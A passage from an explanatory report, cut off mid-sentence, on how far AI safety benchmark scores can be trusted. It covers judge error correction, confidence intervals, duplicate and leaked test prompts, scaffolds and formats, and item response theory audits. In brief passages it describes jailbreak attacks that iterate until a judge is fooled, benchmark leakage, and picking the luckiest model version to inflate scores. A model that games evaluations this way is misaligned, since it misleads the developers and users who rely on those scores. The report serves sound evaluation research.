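The annotators in these studies were not necessarily experts in the harms concerned. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as counsellors, compared its judge with two mental-health specialists. The judge agreed with them on 78% to 87% of responses, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa can be low partly because nearly all the responses in a sample belong to one class, so this doesn't prove that the judge was poor. But it shows that even 87% agreement can be weak evidence that a judge is accurate. There is little evidence on how well judges agree with experts, and more such studies would be useful in biology and chemistry, where an untrained annotator may not know whether instructions are dangerous.

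Scoring methods that need less computing can do much worse. In the study with 185 labelled responses, a program that searched for set phrases labelled fewer than 1% of all responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Gringras (2026) also found that using keywords to detect refusals can change a study's conclusions. Small language models may also be poor judges. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of several sizes with GPT-5 on Norwegian safety scenarios. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, passed or rated as low severity 44% of the failures that GPT-5 rated high or critical, compared with about 10% for the judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters.

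### When judges fail

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which drew on 6,642 human labels of responses to jailbreak attempts, reports the most pessimistic result. The four judges it tested were right only slightly more than half the time on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. But the human labellers saw only responses that another judge had already flagged. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to label and make up most of a typical test. The judges were therefore bad at separating successful jailbreaks from near misses, but they wouldn't mislabel half the responses on an ordinary benchmark.

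This weakness still matters for attacks that try thousands of variations and stop when a judge reports success. With enough attempts, the attacker will find a harmless response that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. Adding more judges does not reliably fix this, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found prompts on which the judges nearly all agreed and were usually wrong.

Style can mislead judges too. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 responses as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that the rewriting hadn't changed which ones were harmful. The share of unsafe responses that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. LLaMA Guard 3, another judge, still missed very few. When Eiras and colleagues placed harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, missed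 every unsafe one.

### Correcting the unsafe rate

When researchers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true unsafe rate. The observed rate has two parts, the unsafe responses that the judge catches and the safe ones that it wrongly flags:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges:

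true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the hypothetical developer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true rate of unsafe responses is then (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 3.8%, which is about 15 of the 400 responses. The judge flagged 12 of those 15 and eight safe responses, for a total of 20.

If the specificity is 0.95 instead, the numerator is zero, and so is the true rate. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses will produce 20 "unsafe" labels from 400 safe responses. If the specificity is 1, the true rate is 6.25%, or 25 responses. A model that scores 5% could therefore have given no unsafe responses, or more than the judge reported.

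These values are realistic. With the error rates from the *AI Security Leaderboard*, the formula corrects an observed 5% to 3.6%. In chemistry, however, its panel wrongly flagged 7.6% of safe responses, so false alarms alone should produce a score above 5%, and the formula turns an observed 5% into a negative rate. Negative rates usually mean the error rates are wrong for the data or were estimated from too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, three of four corrected rates on one dataset fell below zero because the specificity was estimated from just three labelled examples.

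False alarms are a particular problem for very safe models. AILuminate's top grade allows at most 0.1% of responses to be labelled unsafe, so even a perfectly safe model would be expected to miss it if the judge wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of safe responses. At the 2.3% false-alarm rate of the *AI Security Leaderboard*, the judge would label about 276 of that model's responses to 12,000 prompts unsafe, when the limit is 12. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's judge to let few unsafe responses through, and accepted a high false-alarm rate in return. They consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in the scores.

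A judge with low sensitivity misses many harmful responses, so a score near zero is not evidence that the true rate is near zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-transaction agents, describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the defects and in one test reported none.

### How many responses should people label?

With only 400 responses, the developer's best option is to have experts read them all, which would make a correction unnecessary. Experts can't easily read 12,000 responses, so on a larger test they should label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.

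About 500 truly safe responses would be enough to tell a specificity of 0.98 from one of 0.95. The judge would wrongly flag about 10 of them at 0.98 and 25 at 0.95. Ten false alarms give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4% for the false-alarm rate, which excludes 5%. Twenty-five give roughly 3% to 7%, which excludes 2%. With 100 safe responses, the expected counts would be two and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

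If the true rate of unsafe responses is near 4%, a random sample with 500 safe responses would include only about 20 unsafe ones. That is few for estimating sensitivity, and *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) notes that finding enough violations may be the main difficulty when they are rare. The experts can't get around this by reading only the responses that the judge flagged, because the judge would then appear to catch every unsafe response.

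Fortunately, sensitivity matters less when unsafe responses are rare. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged responses, t is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity and b is the specificity. People have labelled m₀ truly safe and m₁ truly unsafe responses. When t is 3.8%, the factor (1 − t)² is about 625 times as large as t², so uncertainty about the specificity usually contributes most of the variance. Suppose the judge labels 12,000 responses, the observed rate is again 5%, and people have labelled 500 safe and 50 unsafe responses. The 95% interval for the true rate is then about 2% to 5.5%. Running more prompts through the judge would barely narrow this interval, because about four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the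 specificity.

The same uncertainty affects a release rule. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether the true rate is below a limit while allowing for judge error. If the developer's limit is 5% and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, a model exactly at the limit would have an observed rate of 5.9%. With the sample sizes above, the observed rate would have to be below about 4.8% to keep the chance of wrongly passing such a model to about 5%. The developer's observed rate of 5% would narrowly fail, even though the corrected estimate is 3.8%.

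The human labels can also be wrong, or can leave out some kinds of responses that the judge has to score. MLCommons checked the judge for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) against 859 labelled responses. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40, but a single reviewer labelled the rest. All 859 came from 15 original prompts, and none came from two attacks that MLCommons added later, so the judge's accuracy on those attacks is unknown.

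### Comparing two models

If a judge is too strict with every model, a comparison between models might still be fair. Ghosh and colleagues make this argument for AILuminate's lower grades. The model's rate and the reference's rate both include false alarms, so they affect the grade less.

The argument is weaker if the judge treats the two models differently. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, agreement between the judge Llama Guard and people had a kappa of 0.83 on responses from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.12 on those from Qwen3-8B. Suppose two models both score 5%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for each. If its specificity is 0.98 on the first model's responses and 0.95 on the second's, the true rates of harmful responses are 3.8% and 0%.

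Correcting both models with a single set of error rates would leave them tied, and in other comparisons it can put the wrong model ahead. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested such comparisons on exam questions with known answers and found a case where the shared correction gave a confident but wrong ranking. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before relying on a shared correction, which requires people to label responses from both.

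## Would the score hold with other prompts, formats and software around the model?

Suppose experts reread the hypothetical developer's 400 responses and confirm that exactly 20 are unsafe. The 5% score is then correct for those prompts, sent once each, in one form, to a model with no other software around it. The generalization inference extends that score to all comparable prompts and test conditions.

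In the simplest case, the developer has to generalise from a sample, like a polling company that questions 400 voters. The test gives the observed rate on its own prompts, but the claim is about the expected rate, which is the average over every prompt in the population that the claim covers. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that for the observed rate to be a sound estimate of the expected one, the prompts must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The prompts must also be drawn independently from a single population, and there must be enough of them. The number needed depends on the claim. A few dozen prompts can show that a model fails less than half the time, but showing that it fails less than once in a thousand takes several thousand.

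### How much could be luck?

Assume for now that the conditions hold. A different 400 prompts from the same population would probably give a slightly different score. Wilson's formula is a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for the expected rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. For 20 unsafe responses in 400, the interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. If the developer will release the chatbot only when the expected rate is at most 5%, this test can't show that the chatbot qualifies. With four times as many prompts and the same observed rate (80 unsafe responses in 1,600), the interval would be about half as wide, from 4.0% to 6.2%.

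A perfect score needs a confidence interval too. If the expected rate of unsafe responses is p, the chance of 400 safe responses in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/400, or 0.75%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A chatbot with no unsafe responses to 400 prompts could still give up to 7,500 unsafe responses to a million requests of the same kind. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the limit for AILuminate's top grade, a developer would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

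Sending the same prompts again doesn't replace testing new ones. Suppose 20 of the 400 prompts always get an unsafe response and the other 380 never do. Sending each prompt ten times gives 200 unsafe responses in 4,000, and the formula returns a narrow interval of 4.4% to 5.7%. But the developer has learned nothing about any other prompt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the expected score on similar questions. Repeated runs help the developer estimate benchmark accuracy, but estimating generalized accuracy also requires more prompts.

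These intervals cover only the population from which the prompts came. If the developer sampled them from a collection of English requests about weapons, the upper bound of 7.6% does not cover requests in Polish or requests about self-harm.

### Prompts that nobody drew at random

Nobody has a list of all harmful requests from which to draw a sample, so people write test prompts, pay others to write them or collect them from earlier tests. The developer can still put its results into Wilson's formula, but the interval at best applies to further prompts that the same people would produce in the same way. One practitioner quoted in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said no set of attacks can be called representative, because "it's kind of a moving target".

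Selecting prompts by their results can bias comparisons between models. Suppose the developer builds its test from prompts that got unsafe responses from its previous model. Some of those failures happened by chance and wouldn't happen again, so the new model will fail on fewer of the prompts than the old one did, even if it is no safer. To compare the two fairly, the developer needs prompts chosen without looking at either model's responses.

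Public test sets often contain near-copies of the same prompt. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity between prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. More than 45% were nearly identical to at least one other prompt (a similarity of 0.95 or more), and over 11% were almost exact copies (0.99). At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, another common test set, had fewer duplicates, at 16% with the same threshold.

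Repeating the same requests in different versions can make the interval much wider. Suppose the developer's 400 prompts are 40 requests, each in ten versions, and the model responds either safely to all ten versions of a request or unsafely to all ten. The 20 unsafe responses then come from two requests. The score is still 5%, but the interval for two failures in 40 is about 1.4% to 16.5%. With no failures, the upper bound would be about 7%, not 0.75%.

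Models don't always treat similar wordings alike, so most cases are less extreme. A formula from survey research covers them:

effective number of prompts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ is the correlation between results for two versions of the same request. If ρ is 0.5, the 400 prompts give about as much information as 73 independent ones.

Duplicate prompts reliably make a score less certain than the number of prompts suggests. Golchin and Wetter also expect them to make models look safer than they are. That will happen if a model has learned to refuse the repeated requests, but a model that fails on a much-repeated request will look less safe than it is.

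Prompts can also be related without being copies. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed results for more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard of ability tests. Some questions remained related even after the analysis accounted for the abilities the benchmarks were supposed to measure. Searching a test for similar wording may therefore miss some related questions.

### Prompts the model has already seen

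Training a model on the test prompts violates the requirement of independence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained as assistants. Each model received some solved examples and a question from a benchmark, and could keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in their input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of the original problems.

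The study then recalculated the models' scores, giving no credit for the leaked questions.

| Base model | Average over 20 benchmarks | With no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The leaks probably raised its score by less than 16.6 points, because the model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. The method could also miss leaks, because a model can learn from a question without being able to reproduce it.

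These were tests of ability, and on a safety benchmark the effect of a leak depends on what the benchmark measures. Training a model to refuse the exact prompts in a refusal test will make it look safer than it is, whereas leaked answers to a virology test will make it look more dangerous than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers some evidence from safety classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful requests. The classifiers did much worse on 145 newly written prompts than on public ones, and the accuracy of one fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. The drop shows that this classifier's score on public prompts was a bad guide to its score on others, but it doesn't prove that the classifier had memorised the public prompts, because the new ones also differed in style.

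Testers can reduce the risk by keeping their prompts secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that also withholds its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Keeping a test secret helps less if the developer can run it repeatedly. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of its chatbot on the same 400 prompts and keeps the one with the lowest unsafe rate. If all 20 versions have an expected rate of 5% and their results vary independently, the best will typically score about 3% by luck. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this kind of reuse doesn't always invalidate a result, but it can make the margin of error much wider. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

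### Why more prompts may not help

Even with fresh, independent prompts, the developer would have results from only one benchmark, in one format. Another benchmark might favour a different model. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, measures how much each of these choices matters by splitting the variation in scores into parts due to the models, items, benchmarks, formats and their combinations.

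The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variation between models' scores that reflects stable differences between the models. It ranges from 0 to 1. For a test that uses b benchmarks with n items each, a simple version is:

G = M ÷ [M + B/b + I/(b × n)]

M is the variance of the models' long-run averages over all benchmarks of the relevant kind. B is the variance from individual models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, and I is the equivalent for single items. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model doesn't lower G, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

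Suppose the standard deviation is 4 percentage points for the models' long-run averages, 8 for benchmarks and 40 for single items. The variances M, B and I are then 16, 64 and 1,600.

| Test | Benchmark error (B/b) | Item error (I/(b × n)) | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 100 items | 64 | 16 | 0.17 |
| 1 benchmark, 400 items | 64 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 1 benchmark, unlimited items | 64 | 0 | 0.20 |
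| 4 benchmarks, 100 items each | 16 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 16 benchmarks, 25 items each | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

With one benchmark, G cannot exceed 0.20, however many items the benchmark has. Spreading the same 400 items over 16 benchmarks raises G to 0.67. Differences between formats, or between the kinds of software around the model, would add similar terms to the formula, and more items would not remove those either.

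Whether the variation between benchmarks counts as error depends on the claim. If the developer claims only that its model does better than another on this benchmark, B belongs with the stable differences. With 400 items, G is then (16 + 64) ÷ (16 + 64 + 4), or 0.95. The scores are therefore reliable for ranking models on this benchmark but poor for ranking them on safety tests in general.

Real data show the same pattern. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed over 30,000 attempts by AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Each agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that passes the model its instructions, runs its tools and decides when to call it again. Within a benchmark, rankings of complete agents had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models, whatever scaffold they used,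 had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. Even unlimited tasks would have raised the figure for models by at most 0.097, because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds. For rankings across different kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These benchmarks measured ability, so the numbers may not carry over to safety.

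### A large test of formats and scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did a similar analysis for safety benchmarks. The October 2026 version covers 60,112 scored responses from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. Its figures differ from those in an earlier version, which used keywords to detect refusals. The models took four benchmarks. BBQ tests for bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The third benchmark combined XSTest and OR-Bench, mainly to detect unnecessary refusals. The fourth tested sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, by having a fictional user describe their views before asking for an opinion.

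Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. The "ReAct" scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The "multi-agent" scaffold had a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer. The "map-reduce" scaffold split each question into sub-questions and had the model answer them separately, then combine the answers.

Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct and 75.0% for multi-agent. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, which is 7.3 percentage points below direct responses (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras had declared in advance that scores within two points of each other would count as equivalent, and ReAct and multi-agent met that standard.

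The drop does not necessarily mean that map-reduce made the models less safe, because it also changed the test itself. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

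Gringras also ran a smaller experiment on the effect of format. Five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice form and in their own words, for 4,400 responses in total.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Own words | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

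Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers moved scores on the safety benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so each difference combines the effects of the format and the scorer. Scores on MMLU were lower with open-ended answers, so the judge wasn't lenient on every benchmark, but it could have been lenient on some. The format also changed which model scored higher on the sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% with multiple-choice answers, but Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 by 75% to 60% with open-ended ones.

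### Opposite effects behind a small average

Map-reduce raised the models' resistance to sycophancy by an average of only 0.4 points. But Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, so the average would have been a very poor prediction for either model.

A score can also improve while part of a model's behavior gets worse. In the combined XSTest and OR-Bench test, 375 of the 500 prompts are harmless, so a model can raise its score by refusing less often. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's rate of unnecessary refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the harmful prompts, down from 94.4% to 83.2%.

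The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in individual results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds can still matter for a particular product. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold.

The study used only simple scaffolds, without web search or other external tools, and none of its benchmarks covered help with weapons or cyberattacks. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduced the drop under map-reduce to 5.6 points, still well outside the two-point margin.

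### What a G between 0 and 0.879 can support

Gringras also calculated G for a single overall safety score. The calculation treated the four benchmarks and the four set-ups (direct use and the three scaffolds) as samples of possible safety benchmarks and set-ups. It covered five models because Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results. G was 0.251, so about a quarter of the variation between the models' overall scores reflected stable differences between them. The largest source of error was that different models did well on different benchmarks.

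The 95% interval for G runs from 0, at which the overall score would be useless for ranking models, to 0.879, at which it would be good enough for many purposes. The study therefore doesn't show whether the score is reliable.

The interval is so wide because there were only five models. Gringras estimated it by repeatedly drawing five models at random from those five, with repeats allowed, and recalculating G each time. Most draws contain only three or four different models, so including or leaving out a single model can change the result a lot. Tens of thousands of responses don't make up for having so few models. The estimate of G also depended on other choices. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0 on the data before Gringras removed faulty records.

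Even a precise estimate of G would depend on which models were tested. G is low when the models are very similar, however good the test is, and the five models' long-run averages differed by a standard deviation of only about 2.6 points. Adding a few models with their refusals deliberately removed would probably have raised G without any improvement in the benchmarks. G also concerns rankings, so a high value wouldn't show that an unsafe rate of 5% is accurate. If a change of format doubled every model's unsafe rate, the ranking would stay the same, but the developer's 5% would become 10%.

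Gringras concludes that these data don't justify using one overall safety score to decide on a release. That is reasonable, since anyone who relies on such a score needs evidence that it is reliable, and an interval that includes 0 doesn't provide it. Gringras projects that a test with 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups would still reach a G of only about 0.51, although that figure is as uncertain as the estimate behind it.

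The hypothetical developer can avoid part of the problem by making a narrower claim. It plans to release one chatbot, with one set of filters and one scaffold, to people who type requests in their own words. If it tests that exact product with requests in that form, it doesn't need the score to hold for multiple-choice questions or for scaffolds it will never use. But the score then applies only to that product, so if the developer later adds software that splits users' requests into parts, it will have to run the test again.

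## Does the score measure a single property such as safety?

Two models, A and B, each receive 200 requests for help with fraud and 200 for help with weapons. Model A refuses 190 of the fraud requests and 170 of the weapons requests, or 90% overall. Model B refuses 160 and 190, or 87.5%. A refused more of these prompts, but the claim that A is safer is supposed to hold for other prompts too. With 100 fraud requests and 300 weapons requests, the same refusal rates would have given A 87.5% and B about 91%.

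The models' ranking depends on the mix of prompts because no single property explains both kinds of refusal. If one did, the model with more of it would do better on both, apart from luck, and the mix wouldn't affect the ranking. A developer who calls one model safer is therefore making an explanation inference and needs evidence that a common property explains performance across the items, which adding more prompts in the same proportions wouldn't provide.

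### How item response theory tests for a common property

Two models can fail different items even on a test of one property, since some items are harder than others and luck plays a part. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical methods from educational testing, helps to tell this apart from a test that mixes several properties. In a common version, the probability that a model responds safely to an item is:

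P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is how much of the property the model has, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models with slightly more of the property from models with slightly less. If b is 1 and a is 2, the chance of a safe response is 50% for a model with a θ of 1, 88% for a θ of 2, and 12% for a θ of 0. If a is only 0.5, the last two chances become 62% and 38%, so a response to the item is much weaker evidence about the model's θ.

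A computer estimates all these values together from a table of which models passed which items. If the items measure a single property, a model that passes the hard items should pass nearly all the easy ones. If some models pass hard fraud items but fail easy weapons items, and others do the reverse, one θ per model will predict the responses badly. Researchers can then give each model several values of θ and check whether this better predicts responses they left out of the estimation.

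### An audit of HELM Safety

HELM Safety is a Stanford leaderboard that averages five safety datasets into one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues used Borsboom's account of validity to look for a single property, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, behind part of that score. Four of the datasets might plausibly measure this tendency. On three of them, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, the 81 models studied passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items.

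Datasets like these are saturated, meaning nearly every model passes nearly every item, so the results barely distinguish between models. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, part of a Stanford database that uses the same responses, also marks that dataset as saturated. A saturated test can still expose an unusually weak model, but it is a poor way to rank the others.

IRT can spread out the models near the top. On Anthropic's red-team prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated θ values ranging from 1.2 to 6.1 for those 67. But these estimates depend on very few failures. On 1,000 prompts, a score of 95.7% means 43 failures and a score of 99.9% means one, so some of the ranking at the top could come from the judge's false alarms.

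HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, was the only benchmark with enough variation for Stewart and colleagues to analyse. It had 398 usable items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models judged each response, and a response passed only if both gave it the top mark.

The auditors held back a random fifth of the responses, fitted several versions of IRT to the rest, and used each version to predict the held-back results. They measured the error by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a version gave to the actual result. A lower log-loss is better. Predicting a 67% chance of passing every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

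| Version of IRT | Log-loss on held-back responses |
|---|---|
| One property; items differ in difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 |
| One property; items differ only in difficulty | 0.330 |
| One property; items differ in difficulty, discrimination and a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 |
| Three properties, for direct, scenario and copyright requests | 0.258 |
| Seven properties, for HarmBench's seven harm topics | 0.255 |

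The best version with one property gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72%, compared with 77% for the version with three, which did better in all five random splits of the data. One property therefore predicts the responses fairly well, but not as well as several do. The versions with three and seven properties performed almost equally well, so the audit doesn't establish how many properties there are.

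The 0.470 in the first row looks like the result of a fitting problem. The version in the second row is a special case of the first, so the first should fit the training responses at least as well, but the audit's figures imply that it fitted them much worse. The comparison is cleaner between models that let items differ only in difficulty, where log-loss falls from 0.330 with one property to 0.263 with three.

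Copyright seems to account for much of this gap. The estimated tendencies to refuse direct requests and scenario requests correlated at 0.785 with each other, but at 0.45 and 0.60 with the copyright estimate. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a request as harmful. When they removed the copyright items, the two-property version still did better than the one-property version in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. That gap may be overstated, because the comparison used the same kind of one-property version that did badly on the full set. The full HarmBench score doesn't measure a single tendency to refuse, but without the copyright items it may come close to doing so for these models.

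### Does it matter who built the model?

If a tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the responses, two models with equally strong tendencies should have the same chance of passing an item, whoever built them. School examiners check for violations of a similar rule, which are called differential item functioning. For instance, a mathematics question about cricket might be easier for English pupils than for American pupils who are just as good at mathematics.

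Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse, then compared the two developers' pass rates on each item within each band. To guard against chance differences, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer effect and flagged only items with differences larger than almost any in the simulations. They flagged 13 of the 398 items, but only one when they instead matched models separately on direct, scenario and copyright requests.

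One explanation is that matching on the overall score paired models that weren't alike, such as one that was strict about copyright with one that was strict about scenarios. The auditors say the result is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because they estimated the models' tendencies from the same items they were checking. If one developer's models were better at refusing every kind of scenario request, their estimated tendency to refuse such requests would also be higher. Matching on that tendency would then remove a real difference between the developers from the comparison, and no single item would stand out.

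The groups were also small, and models from one developer aren't independent because they share training methods. A flagged item doesn't show which developer's models are safer overall. Closed models passed 78% of items on average and open models 51%, but the auditors flagged no items in that comparison because the check detects only differences that remain after matching.

### Different benchmarks, different properties

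HarmBench is only one dataset, and a wider set of benchmarks might still measure a single property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate θ for each of eight benchmarks and looked for common factors across 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variation, and three together explained 77%.

The first factor is called refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both measure it, and their scores have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench, which gives credit for answering harmless requests, had correlations of about −0.7 with both, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The second factor, truthfulness, had a correlation of only 0.01 with strictness, so how often a model refuses can't be used to predict how truthful it is.

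The third factor, "contextual harm", is less convincing. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that a program scores by looking for set phrases. A shared scoring method can make benchmarks look alike. Desai and colleagues compared 48 benchmarks of safety and ability and found that whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted similar rankings better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves treat only the existence of at least two factors as firmly established.

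Benchmarks with the same label don't always measure the same property. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that rankings agreed across benchmarks for fraud but much less across those for privacy. Desai and colleagues found that correlations within the groups of benchmarks they labelled "refusal", "bias" and "safety detection" were often close to zero or negative. They caution that this may be because the concepts are broad rather than because the tests are badly made.

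Spagliardi and colleagues found that, on each of six benchmarks, one θ per model reproduced the ranking by ordinary score almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.97. This is weak evidence that a benchmark measures a single property, because θ and the ordinary score come from the same responses and would agree closely even if the benchmark mixed several properties. Similarly, a weighted average of a pupil's marks in French and mathematics will usually be close to the plain average. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety might not be a single trait.

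### Do safety scores measure general capability?

A common property could also be something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks largely measure how capable a model is. A company could then train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

To test this, they combined results from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, after orienting every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

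| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (knowledge of moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the passage gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the passage doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP (less hazardous knowledge counts as safer) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

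For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were barely distinguishable from capability tests. Ren and colleagues estimate that about half of safety benchmarks have this problem. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do.

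An improvement can still be real when the correlation is high, because a user who gets fewer false answers is better off whether safety work or a larger model caused the change. But the score is then poor evidence of a separate property called safety, or of special effort by the developer. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

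The table also suggests that more capable models aren't safer in every way. Models that did better on TruthfulQA tended to know more about weapons and to be more sycophantic. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but capability and safety don't always rise together in newer models either. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

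### A test that "always unsafe" can pass

The same questions arise for AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct.

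A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records. If π is the share of records that are unsafe, its F1 is:

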